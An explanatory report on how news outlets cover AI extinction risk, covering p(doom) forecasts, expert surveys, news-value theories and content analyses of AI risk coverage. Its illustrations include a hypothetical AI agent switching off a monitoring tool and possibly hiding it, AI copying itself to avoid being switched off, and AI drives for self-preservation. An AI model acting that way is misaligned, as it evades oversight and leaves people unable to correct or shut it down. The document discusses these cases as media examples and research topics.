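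That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament as the most careful attempt to gather it. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events such as elections and wars, tried to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

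Superforecasters have track records, but these are very weak evidence of how well they predict rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second might overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But the two forecasters differ on only about one forecast in a hundred, and their scores on those barely differ. To be 95% sure of telling them apart, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring method and about a trillion under another. A real forecaster could exaggerate every remote danger for a whole career without anyone being able to detect it from their scores.

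Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, and a high p(doom) can be a way of showing commitment to the cause. These suspicions are reasonable, but biases can also lower an estimate, for example if someone's salary depends on selling AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention possible underestimates only in a note, and set them aside because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof.

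This critique is much stronger against estimates of catastrophe than against estimates of AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept forecasts of progress toward milestones that are meaningful outside of testing, because forecasters can build a track record by predicting one milestone after another.

Their argument is also about government. A state that bans a technology has to justify the ban to people who lose by it, while a newspaper that reports a forecast forces nobody to do anything. An editor can therefore print an estimate that would be too weak to support a law. But constant repetition can lead readers to trust a guess more than the evidence warrants.

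### Why uncertainty is not safety

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people shouldn't stop worrying just because the numbers are guesses. He calls it the safe uncertainty fallacy to claim that nobody has any idea what will happen and then conclude, "Therefore, it'll be fine." Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical technology, that extinction is only one of many distant possibilities, and that society should go ahead.

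Alexander's main example is a hundred-mile-long starship approaching Earth. It would have no reference class, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Past cases can also support opposite answers. Humanity has survived a hundred major inventions since the start of farming, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander says that more intelligent species have succeeded earlier human ancestors and wiped them out about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. Both comparisons are loose, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes as much as Alexander's point about worry.

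People who refuse to name a number are still making an estimate. Alexander, who put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%, asks whether Cowen's "distant possibility" means 1%, 5–10% or 33%. A newsroom with no AI reporter is acting as if the risk were small or coverage were useless, even if nobody there has said so. Naming a figure at least lets other people challenge the estimate.

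Alexander goes too far in saying that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose a reader knows nothing about three possible causes of human extinction, only one of which could be the actual cause. Giving each a 50% probability adds up to 150%, but the total can't exceed 100%. A forecaster can't derive a probability from total ignorance and still has to give reasons for an estimate.

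Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid the fallacy. They recommend that governments adopt policies that would help across a range of risks, even if the risk from AI turned out to be negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the danger. In a comment on their essay, Englander asked how they could be confident of that if the future is so hard to predict. This is a good objection, because predicting how restrictions would affect the risk requires evidence too.

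### Why experts disagree

If estimates of catastrophe rest on judgement, it matters why informed people disagree so much. Field's survey of 111 specialists suggests an explanation. Their answers fell into two clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that others overstate catastrophic risks and that someone can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. People who expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control were more likely to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe.

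People were especially clearly divided over whether humans can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a five-point agreement scale, those who wanted to build AGI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted to build it averaged 1.8.

Less concerned respondents also knew less about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of, or knew only the name of, instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying switched on. Respondents more familiar with the idea were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23) and accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. The gap was wider for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among respondents who knew the subject well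 or fairly well, 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The causation may also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, and safety researchers learn these terms as part of their job. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four passages to read, which hardly changed their opinions. A short passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far, but the result suggests that the experts were not just missing a few facts. Similarly, a follow-up study by the persuasion tournament's organisers traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

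### The number, the range or the reasons

Editors can guard against Pascal's mugging by asking whether an alarming claim would still matter if they counted only people now alive. Hubinger's estimate easily passes this test. A claim that becomes urgent only when quadrillions of future people are counted belongs in an article about philosophy and shouldn't displace front-page coverage of a war.

One person's p(doom) is worth printing when the fact that they hold it is news, as it was with Hubinger. The article should present the figure as that person's opinion and state the event, the period and any conditions it covers. Readers may learn little from it without an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They thought that was about a thousand times too high for an optimist.

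A range of estimates is better than one famous person's figure because it shows how much people disagree. But it isn't like an opinion poll's margin of error, because every forecaster could be wrong in the same direction. Averages can hide the disagreement. Bates makes this point in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* about estimates that span several orders of magnitude. If half of a group says 0.1% and the other half says 20%, the average is about 10%, though nobody in the group believes that. An editor should print both figures and say who gave them.

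The reasons behind a risk estimate deserve the most space in news coverage. Narayanan and Kapoor want every forecast to explain its evidence and method clearly, which is as useful to a newspaper reader as to a minister. Readers can't check whether the risk is 3% or 12%, but they can follow an argument about whether a company could switch off an AI system that had copied itself elsewhere, and a reporter can ask the company what it would do. For forecasts of AI progress, the number deserves more prominence, along with the forecaster's track record.

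## How do newsrooms choose stories, and how does that differ from weighing expected harm?

Editors choose front-page stories quickly and mostly by feel, and they rarely multiply probabilities by stakes. When researchers ask them why something is news, a typical answer is "It just is!" Researchers have therefore used what newspapers print to infer news values, the features that seem to get an event chosen, such as conflict, surprise and closeness to the reader. Probability hardly figures in the standard lists, except that an unexpected event makes better news once it has happened.

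### What gets an event into the paper

The best-known list of factors that make events newsworthy comes from *The Structure of Foreign News*. Galtung and Ruge (1965) compared the world to a vast number of radio stations broadcasting at once, and asked which signals would make someone turning the dial stop and listen. From this they derived eight factors that they expected to apply in any culture, and they added four more that they thought mattered at least in the West.

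Their first factor, which they called frequency, matters most for AI. An event makes news more easily if it unfolds in about the time between two issues of a newspaper. A murder does, but a dam takes years to build, so the press ignores the construction and reports the inauguration. The other general factors favour events that are:

- large;
- easy to interpret;
- culturally close or relevant to the reader;
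- in line with what people expect or want;
- surprising within those limits;
- about a subject already in the news;
- different from the other stories on the page.

Galtung and Ruge's four Western factors favour elite nations, elite people, events that one person seems to have caused, and bad outcomes. They thought bad news did well partly because bad events tend to happen quickly enough to fit the news cycle. A fatal accident takes a moment, for example, while bringing up a child takes many years.

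AI progress, like the construction of a dam, tends to go unreported because it is gradual. Models get better at many tasks over many months, while a product launch happens on one day, which the company chooses. Galtung and Ruge expected publicity-minded people to arrange inaugurations because daily news is more likely to cover events that happen within a day.

Galtung and Ruge also predicted that everyone who passes a story on, from the reporter to the reader, exaggerates whatever made it newsworthy. The retelling of Evan Hubinger's "within the next decade" as "by 2030" fits this prediction. But they reasoned mostly from first principles. They had no observations of journalists at work, and they tested only some of their ideas, on 1,262 cuttings from four Norwegian newspapers' coverage of crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus.

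In *What is news?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2016) tested a later list of ten news values on a much wider range of news. They read 711 leading stories from the news pages of ten British newspapers in November 2014 and marked which values each story had. Bad news was the most common, in 62% of the stories, followed by surprise (49%) and entertainment (47%). Magnitude, the value closest to the stakes in an expected-value calculation, came seventh, in 23%. It covers the number of people involved or the potential impact. The count leaves out stories that editors rejected, though, and perhaps few events of great magnitude happened that month.

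Harcup and O'Neill then expanded the list to 15 values. The table gives an example of AI news, real or invented, for each of the 11 that matter here.

| News value | Example |
|---|---|
| Exclusivity | Vox reveals the agreements that OpenAI pressed departing staff to sign |
| Bad news | An AI agent deletes a hospital's appointment records |
| Conflict | Two forecasters argue over whether superintelligence is near |
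| Surprise | A senior US official calls a 15% p(doom) optimistic |
| Audio-visuals | A chart of AI abilities turns sharply upwards |
| Shareability | A resignation post frightens or angers the people who read it |
| Drama | A jury decides whether a company must pay for its chatbot's advice |
| Follow-up | A second researcher resigns a week after the first |
| Power elite | The head of Anthropic gives a 25% chance that things go very badly |
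| Relevance | AI agents replace staff at a company that most readers use |
| Magnitude | A forecaster warns that AI could kill everyone |

The other four are entertainment, celebrity, good news and the news organisation's own agenda.

Magnitude measures how large an outcome could be but not how likely it is. An editor who chose stories by magnitude alone would therefore cover any claim with high enough stakes, however improbable, as in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging. In practice, the other news values usually keep far-fetched claims out of the news, except when a famous person repeats them.

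### Why attention to a problem fades

News values apply to one story at a time. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, described what happens to a whole problem over several years. He argued that public concern about most American domestic problems follows an issue-attention cycle, which depends less on changes in the problem than on rising interest followed by boredom. It has five stages:

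1. **Pre-problem.** Something is badly wrong and some experts or interest groups are alarmed, but the public has hardly noticed. Downs thought conditions were usually worse at this point than when the public became interested.
2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People also become confident that society can solve the problem soon.
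3. **Realising the cost.** People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because millions benefit from whatever causes the problem. Cars cause smog and traffic jams, but their owners like having them.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and stop thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering the second stage.
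5. **Post-problem.** Concern stays low, with occasional revivals, but organisations founded during the excitement usually survive. The US government's Office of Economic Opportunity outlasted the public's interest in poverty.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people didn't suffer from it directly, a majority or a powerful minority benefited from its causes, and it wasn't exciting in itself or had stopped being so. Extreme AI risk has the first two features, since everyone may be exposed to it but nobody has suffered from it yet, and many people and companies gain from AI. The third is less clear, because extinction is an exciting idea but television has nothing to film. Downs noted that interest in the problems behind the riots fell sharply once the riots were no longer on the news every night.

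Downs's issue-attention cycle may be a poor guide to AI in one way, because each new AI system could alarm people again, while smog changed little from 1971 to 1972. Critics have also complained that Downs used too many stages and ignored how one issue can raise or lower attention to another. Some concerns hardly fade. The economy, for example, has been a perennial worry in Gallup's polling.

Downs's fifth stage slightly weakens the case for sustained coverage. An organisation created during a burst of concern can keep working after reporters lose interest, provided it has staff and a budget. Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce may be an example. But someone still has to notice if such an organisation stops doing its job.

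### Competition for limited space

In Downs's account, a new problem arrives while people are tiring of the old one. Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) put this kind of competition at the centre of their model of public arenas, the media and other places where people argue about social problems. Each arena has a limited carrying capacity, and advocates compete to get their problems in and keep them there. Keeping a problem there takes sustained drama, so advocates keep redefining it. Because the arenas are linked, attention in one can build attention in others.

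Problems compete for attention in Hilgartner and Bosk's model, which Geels and Penna (2015) summarise in a passage quoted in the blog post *Celebrity status*. A few become famous, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep raising them, and most get little. In this model, a serious AI risk can go unreported because something else was more dramatic that week.

In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) measured how much competition between stories matters. In May 1999, a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people on the same day that a student shot and wounded six classmates at a school near Atlanta. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but did not cover the storm, and the US government sent no relief. About a year earlier, on a quieter news day, the networks had covered an Indian storm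 of similar size. Two days later, the American ambassador declared it a disaster, which released aid.

Two storms are weak evidence, but Eisensee and Strömberg studied 5,212 natural disasters that occurred between 1968 and 2002. Worse disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't wouldn't show whether coverage itself increased aid. They therefore used the Olympic Games, which push disasters off the news without changing how much help the victims need. They also measured competing news by counting the minutes that each evening bulletin gave to its first three items. On the day of the verdict in O.J. Simpson's murder trial, those items took up 16 and a half minutes, and NBC covered nothing else.

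During the Olympics, a disaster was about 5 percentage points less likely to receive news coverage and about 6 points less likely to receive American relief. The networks covered only about one disaster in ten and the government helped with about one in five, so these are large drops. A disaster during the Games had to kill three times as many people to have the same chance of relief as one at another time. For disasters that made the news only when little else was happening, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though the standard error was about 25 points. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points.

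The type of disaster mattered even more than the timing. The table shows how many deaths it took for each type to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that killed one person, when the country, time of year and number of people affected were the same.

| Type of disaster | Share covered by US networks | Deaths needed for equal coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
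| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Landslide | 7% | 882 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The figure for food shortages is less precise than it looks. In the model behind these ratios, ten times as many deaths raises the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points, and a volcano's chance is about 64 points higher than that of a food shortage with the same death toll. Closing that gap takes between four and five tenfold increases in deaths, which gives a ratio of nearly 40,000. If the gap were 10 points (about one standard error) smaller, the ratio would be roughly 7,500, still enormous. The data also included only 38 food shortages. The paper's introduction gives 40,000 as the figure for droughts, apparently by mistake.

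Disasters that build up slowly mostly got little coverage. Andrew Natsios, who ran the US aid agency, explained that a famine offers fewer spectacular events to report than an earthquake. If AI causes harm through a gradual loss of human control, the early stages will look more like a food shortage than a volcanic eruption. Eisensee and Strömberg also found some evidence that audiences don't quickly tire of a subject. A disaster was about 7 percentage points more likely to get coverage if the networks had reported one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days. Coverage of one AI incident may therefore make coverage of the next more likely, at least for a few days.

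### Deaths and headlines

Coverage of deaths within the United States is just as uneven. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes' shares of US deaths in 2023 with their shares of coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and on the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism together got more than half. In the New York Times, homicide's share of the coverage was 43 times its share of the deaths, and for terrorism, which killed 16 people that year, the ratio was over 18,000. The three outlets differed little, despite their different politics. Our World in Data included only articles that mentioned a cause several times, to avoid counting passing mentions such as those in obituaries.

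Terrorism gets disproportionate news coverage even over a long period that includes the attacks of September 2001. A single quiet year would exaggerate the disproportion, because terrorism can kill thousands of people in a day and then almost nobody for years. *How News Coverage Distorts America's Leading Causes of Death*, from the Annenberg School for Communication, describes an analysis by Isch of 823,406 American news articles from 1999 to 2020. The analysis found one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease and 36 articles for every death from terrorism, or about 11,600 times as many articles per death.

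These comparisons show that editors don't cover dangers in proportion to the harm they cause. That doesn't mean they should, since the hundredth article about heart disease might prevent very little harm.

It is also unclear how much the imbalance distorts what people believe. Our World in Data cites a survey in which 33% of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But people who already fear crime may read more about it. A press release from the Technical University of Munich (Becker, 2024) describes a study in which deaths among people's own acquaintances affected their sense of risk more than the media did. People have no such experience of an AI takeover, so they may rely more on the media when they judge that risk.

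### Three AI stories, ranked twice

Suppose three stories about American AI companies reach a newspaper on the same day:

- A standard measure of AI ability, such as METR's time horizon, has kept rising at its usual rate.
- A company discloses that one of its AI agents switched off a monitoring tool during a routine task. The company noticed quickly, and nobody was hurt.
- A little-known safety researcher resigns from a leading AI company and warns that AI may kill everyone.

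Galtung and Ruge suggested marking each factor as present or absent and adding up the marks. The first part of the table does this with 11 of their 12 factors, leaving out the one that depends on the other stories on the page.

The second part estimates how much each story should change a reader's mind. The reader starts with the 2% risk from the earlier example (a 20% chance of rapid progress times a 10% chance that it ends in catastrophe). How far that estimate should move depends on how much more likely the story would be if the answer to the question were yes than if it were no. All the marks and percentages are illustrative.

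| | Steady rise | Agent incident | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens between two issues | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Easy to interpret | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Close or relevant to readers | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fits what people expect of AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Surprising | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Subject already in the news | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elite nation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Elite person | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| About an individual | 0 | 0 | 1 |
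| Negative | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| News score out of 11 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Question it bears on | Will progress be rapid? | Would it end in catastrophe? | Would it end in catastrophe? |
| Chance of the story if yes | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| Chance of the story if no | 45% | 60% | 90% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Reader's risk estimate afterwards | 3.3% | 2.9% | 2.2% |

The reader multiplies the odds by the ratio. A 20% chance of rapid progress means odds of 1 to 4. The steady rise doubles the odds to 2 to 4, which is a one in three chance. A tenth of that is 3.3%.

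The two rankings are exact opposites. The resignation ranks highest as news because it has a person, a date and a frightening message. It is weak evidence because AI companies employ many researchers who worry about extinction, and one of them would probably resign with a warning eventually even if the danger were small. The steady rise is the strongest evidence of the three, but on most days editors would be unlikely to run it.

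How the three events rank as evidence depends on the details. Someone who follows the measure every month and was nearly sure it would keep rising learns little from one more point on the chart. A resigning researcher who revealed an unpublished test result might provide the best evidence of the three. An incident would count for more if the agent had hidden what it did and the company couldn't explain why. Reporters can find out such details, and an article about a resignation should say whether the researcher disclosed anything new.

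Galtung and Ruge also expected that an event that scored low on one factor could make up for it by scoring high on others. An editor can make the steady rise more newsworthy in this way, by waiting until the measure passes a round number or by publishing a striking chart. One of the most widely shared British news items on Twitter in 2014 was a graphic of the number of Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces over time. Harcup and O'Neill took it as a sign that good visuals can make news out of data without a new event.

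### The defence of news values

Defenders of editors' choices point out that readers need news they can use. Owen (2019), in Nieman Lab, quotes Hannah Ritchie of Our World in Data, who thought some mismatch between coverage and deaths made sense because information can prevent a death. Someone who reads about the symptoms of cancer, for example, may go to the doctor. By this standard, the agent incident could deserve the most space of the three AI stories, even though it isn't the strongest evidence. Companies can restrict what their own agents can switch off, and legislators can ask why the developer's safeguards failed. Most readers can't act immediately on a forecast of extinction, although they can consider it when they vote.

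Newspapers also have to keep their readers. Ritchie asked how much anyone could say about kidney disease to readers who expect updates by the minute. Our World in Data concedes that a newspaper constantly covering heart disease and kidney failure would be boring and would soon go out of business, so it would no longer prevent any harm.

The other main defence of preferring events is that reporters can verify them. When an AI agent misbehaves, a reporter can ask for the logs, talk to the customer and compare the company's account with other people's. Nobody can check whether a forecast about 2030 is right until then. A reporter can check who made it, how, and how well that person's earlier forecasts turned out, but that doesn't verify the forecast itself. A preference for events keeps out many confident predictions that nobody could test.

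This caution can delay coverage until a warning is useless. The ozone hole wasn't news while it was only a theoretical prediction. It became news when satellite pictures showed it, and there was still time to act then. Comparable proof of human extinction would come only after it had happened.

The verification defence also fails to explain the rankings in the table. Other researchers can check the measurement of the steady rise, yet it gets the lowest news score. Reporters can confirm that the researcher resigned, but they can't confirm the warning, which makes the story exciting. Newsrooms that apply news values therefore don't reliably exclude untestable forecasts. They publish one when somebody does something dramatic while making it, as a researcher did in September 2026.

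Commercial pressures weaken the claim that news values match what readers can use. Harcup and O'Neill review research suggesting that news values reflect newsroom routines, culture and money more than what citizens want or need. Expensive stories are less likely to appear, and hard-pressed journalists more readily use a well-prepared press release. This favours an AI company's launch over an outsider's slow investigation. But letting readers choose might make things worse. In a German study that Harcup and O'Neill cite, online and social media audiences were less keen than journalists on politics and other socially significant stories.

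Editors can report a slow trend without giving up news values. Galtung and Ruge noted that weekly reviews, quarterlies and yearbooks partly make up for what daily papers miss. Governments solved the same problem for unemployment and inflation by publishing the figures on fixed dates, which gives reporters an event every month even when little has changed. Measures of AI ability could also come out on fixed dates.

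## How much coverage have AI risks received, and which risks get it?

By September 2026, critics in several countries thought that doom dominated AI news. Bode complained of "hyperbolic doomsday gibberish" in the American press. In France, Prévost (2026), in *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all"), saw another media panic. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, written for the conservative media watchdog NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) called AI the "consensus top story" on the main American evening newscasts and said that ABC and NBC were echoing hysterical fears. In the Irish Times article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, Linehan (2026) complained more mildly that coverage of the AI debate left readers without enough answers.

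Researchers who counted AI news articles from earlier years found that extinction was a minor theme. They used content analysis, the systematic coding of a sample of texts to measure what they cover and how. Their counts stop in June 2026 at the latest, so they can't show whether the critics were right about September.

### Extinction in the news of 27 countries

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) measured coverage of AI risks most directly, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They searched a database of English-language online news from January 2022 to October 2024 for 41 terms, such as "chatbot" and "facial recognition". That period includes the launch of ChatGPT and the 2023 warnings that AI could cause human extinction. They kept only established national outlets and were able to download 42,853 articles from 27 countries.

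GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, picked out the articles that described an effect of AI, summarised each harm they reported, and sorted the harms into categories. It found at least one harm in 16,312 articles. An article can count towards several categories.

| Type of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, deception, election interference | 50.6% |
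| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Sexual deepfakes, hate speech | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

Of the articles Allaham and colleagues downloaded, about 1,180, or 2.8%, were about existential risk. They concluded that news coverage focused more on tangible present risks than on what public figures said about superintelligence.

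Ranking fifth of six makes existential risk look more neglected than it was, because the societal category combines many harms. Before using GPT-4o, two of the researchers sorted 1,060 harms by hand under 30 narrower labels. Existential risk came eighth, with 38 harms, one more than either discrimination or political misuse. The researchers also left six of their twelve broad categories out of the ranking, mostly because GPT-4o was bad at recognising them.

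Existential risks appeared in 9.0% of the European articles about harms and 6.7% of the North American ones, and Africa had the lowest share. Across all regions, right-leaning outlets mentioned them more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% compared with 6.8%).

### The harms that did get covered

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares six countries in more detail. It covers the same months and draws on the same database, so the two samples must overlap and shouldn't count as independent evidence. It uses seven types of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier classifications. The table gives each type's share of the 12,385 articles that reported a harm, and the countries where it was most and least common.

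| Type of risk | All six countries | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 36% | South Africa, 45% | Israel, 25% |
| Malicious use | 33% | Australia, 39% | United States, 31% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20% | Israel, 26% | India, 16% |
| AI safety, failures and limitations | 19% | Israel, 21% | Australia, 14% |
| Misinformation | 19% | Australia, 22% | Israel, 15% |
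| Privacy and security | 15% | Israel, 19% | United States, 14% |
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 9% | United Kingdom, 11% | Israel, 6% |

Extinction falls under the category of safety, failures and limitations, which also includes AI systems that work badly or that nobody can explain. An article about a chatbot giving unreliable answers counts the same as one about AI escaping human control, so the 19% can't be used to estimate coverage of extreme risk. The figures for Israel and South Africa are also rough, because each is based on fewer than 300 articles.

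Right-leaning and left-leaning American outlets differed in which harms they covered. Misuse appeared in 43% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 36% of those from left-leaning ones, while socioeconomic and environmental harms appeared in 26% of right-leaning articles and 37% of left-leaning ones. Discrimination appeared more often in right-leaning articles (36% against 25%), but the two groups meant different things by it. Right-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots biased against conservatives and an image generator that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage algorithms that turned down applicants of colour, and about police who wrongly arrested a pregnant woman after a facial recognition error.

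Allaham and colleagues found that, within the safety category, left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable systems with weak guardrails, while right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might cause mass harm or extinction. The right-leaning group was small, though, and two opinionated websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters, supplied more than half of its articles.

### From one article a month to a major talking point

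Nerlich (2023) covers a longer period in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, a University of Nottingham blog post. On 8 June 2023, Nerlich searched the newspaper archive Nexis for articles that mentioned both AI and "existential risk". The search found just over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The first British article appeared in 2007, so the British press as a whole averaged about one a month from then on.

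Famous people and new institutions prompted much of this coverage. In 2012 Cambridge academics and a co-founder of Skype set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which some tabloids called the centre for Terminator studies. In 2014 and 2015 Stephen Hawking warned about AI and Elon Musk called it humanity's "biggest existential threat". Interest rose from about 2017 and surged in the spring of 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

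Coverage just before ChatGPT's release was especially sober. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles with AI as their central topic, published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand. Of the 208 articles, 90% focused on the present and 53% mentioned AI's technical shortcomings. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses. When the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" appeared at all, it was usually in criticism of unrealistic visions.

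The article came out in 2026, but it describes a lull in AI news. The number of AI articles in the three papers peaked in 2019, fell, and then soared in 2023. The findings are good evidence of how serious newspapers treated AI when progress seemed slow, but weak evidence of how the same papers treat it now.

The most recent count is *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), from CARMA, a company that measures media coverage for public relations departments. It covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. Among mentions of AI's opportunities or risks, 67% concerned opportunities, down from 72% in 2025. The share of positive coverage fell from 57% to 47%.

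AI risk was therefore getting more attention months before September, but mostly for risks other than catastrophe. CARMA tracked 16 recurring narratives, and AI as an existential threat was not among the top four, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between the United States and China. The loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons overtook it in 2026. The danger of AI helping people make biological or chemical weapons ranked last in the media among eight sources of distrust in AI, although it is one of the likelier routes to a catastrophe.

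CARMA's figures deserve less weight than the academic ones. Its sample averages two articles per outlet per month, far fewer than a leading outlet publishes about AI, so the results depend heavily on how the company chose the articles. But the direction of its findings matches the older studies, and a firm that advises companies on their reputations has no obvious reason to play down threats to its clients.

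### Industry supplies the news

News coverage of AI has often focused on companies rather than catastrophic risks. *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, by Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, reviews the research. A 2018 study by the institute found that nearly 60% of British news articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. Industry also provided 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as universities did. Researchers in Canada found that newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science, and quoted very few critics. A review of 30 studies found that most described largely positive coverage with an economic focus.

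Articles about new products make the overall coverage of AI positive, but many computer scientists and people in the technology industry have the opposite impression. People remember one article with a Terminator picture better than ten about new products. Nielsen reports that several people in these fields complain in private that coverage is relentlessly negative and constantly about "killer robots". Such articles exist, and the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt has documented journalism that puts extinction ahead of present harms. A study of British headlines about generative AI found that they swung between great promise and imminent danger.

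Vicsek and colleagues found that the emphasis of articles varied with the sources they quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% mainly emphasised benefits. The figure fell to 46% when reporters also quoted someone else, and to 12% when they quoted nobody with a stake. Activists appeared in eight of the 208 articles, and seven of those eight were mainly about costs. The sources didn't necessarily cause these differences, because a product launch attracts different sources from a lawsuit. Newspapers also differed when they used the same kind of sources. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the New York Times emphasised costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

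Industry-led coverage can include warnings about AI. Chief executives were still the most prominent commentators in Sanchis's 2026 sample, and one of the top three was Dario Amodei, who has repeatedly warned of catastrophe. A reporter who relies on AI companies for news will therefore report some of their fears as well as their product launches. Warnings from people without a company or a famous name have a harder time getting covered, as the usual news values would suggest.

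### What the counts can't measure

All of these studies count every article equally, whether it ran on the front page of a national newspaper or hardly anybody opened it, and whether it is about extinction or mentions it in one sentence. In the six-country study, Forbes contributed 836 articles and the New York Times only 366, partly because the researchers couldn't download articles behind paywalls. They obtained only 17.5% of the articles on their list for that study, and 26% for the 27-country one. None of the studies include television bulletins, so they would have missed the newscasts that annoyed Bonilla.

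A study's results also depend on its search terms. Nerlich's search required the exact phrase "existential risk". The 2023 statement by AI leaders used the words "risk of extinction", so an article that quoted it without using Nerlich's phrase would not have counted. The list of terms in the two larger studies is too broad, since it includes "virtual reality" and "weapons system", which can bring in articles that have little to do with AI. These extra articles make the 2.8% figure too low as a share of real AI news.

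Machine coding probably makes the figure too high. When Allaham and colleagues tested GPT-4o against the 1,060 harms they had sorted by hand, it found 95% of the existential ones, but only 75% of the harms it labelled existential really were. It labelled about 48 harms as existential when the correct number was 38. If its error rates were the same across all the articles, the true share would be nearer 5.7% of articles about harms, or 2.2% of all the articles downloaded. The prompt printed in the paper also defines existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently because someone pasted in another category's definition. GPT-4o seems to have relied mostly on the category's name, but the mistake may explain some of its errors.

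The model was much worse at identifying statements that described no harm, correctly labelling only about five of the 97 in the test. Human coders have weaknesses too, but these are easier to check on 208 articles than on 42,853.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that could follow coverage into the autumn of 2026. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says the monitor uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts these events into 14 themes, such as child safety and cyberattacks, and tracks which are gaining or losing attention. But the monitor is built to find incidents and hazards, so it is poorly suited to measuring coverage of warnings about the future, such as a researcher's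 resignation, which can be major news even if no AI system has done anything.

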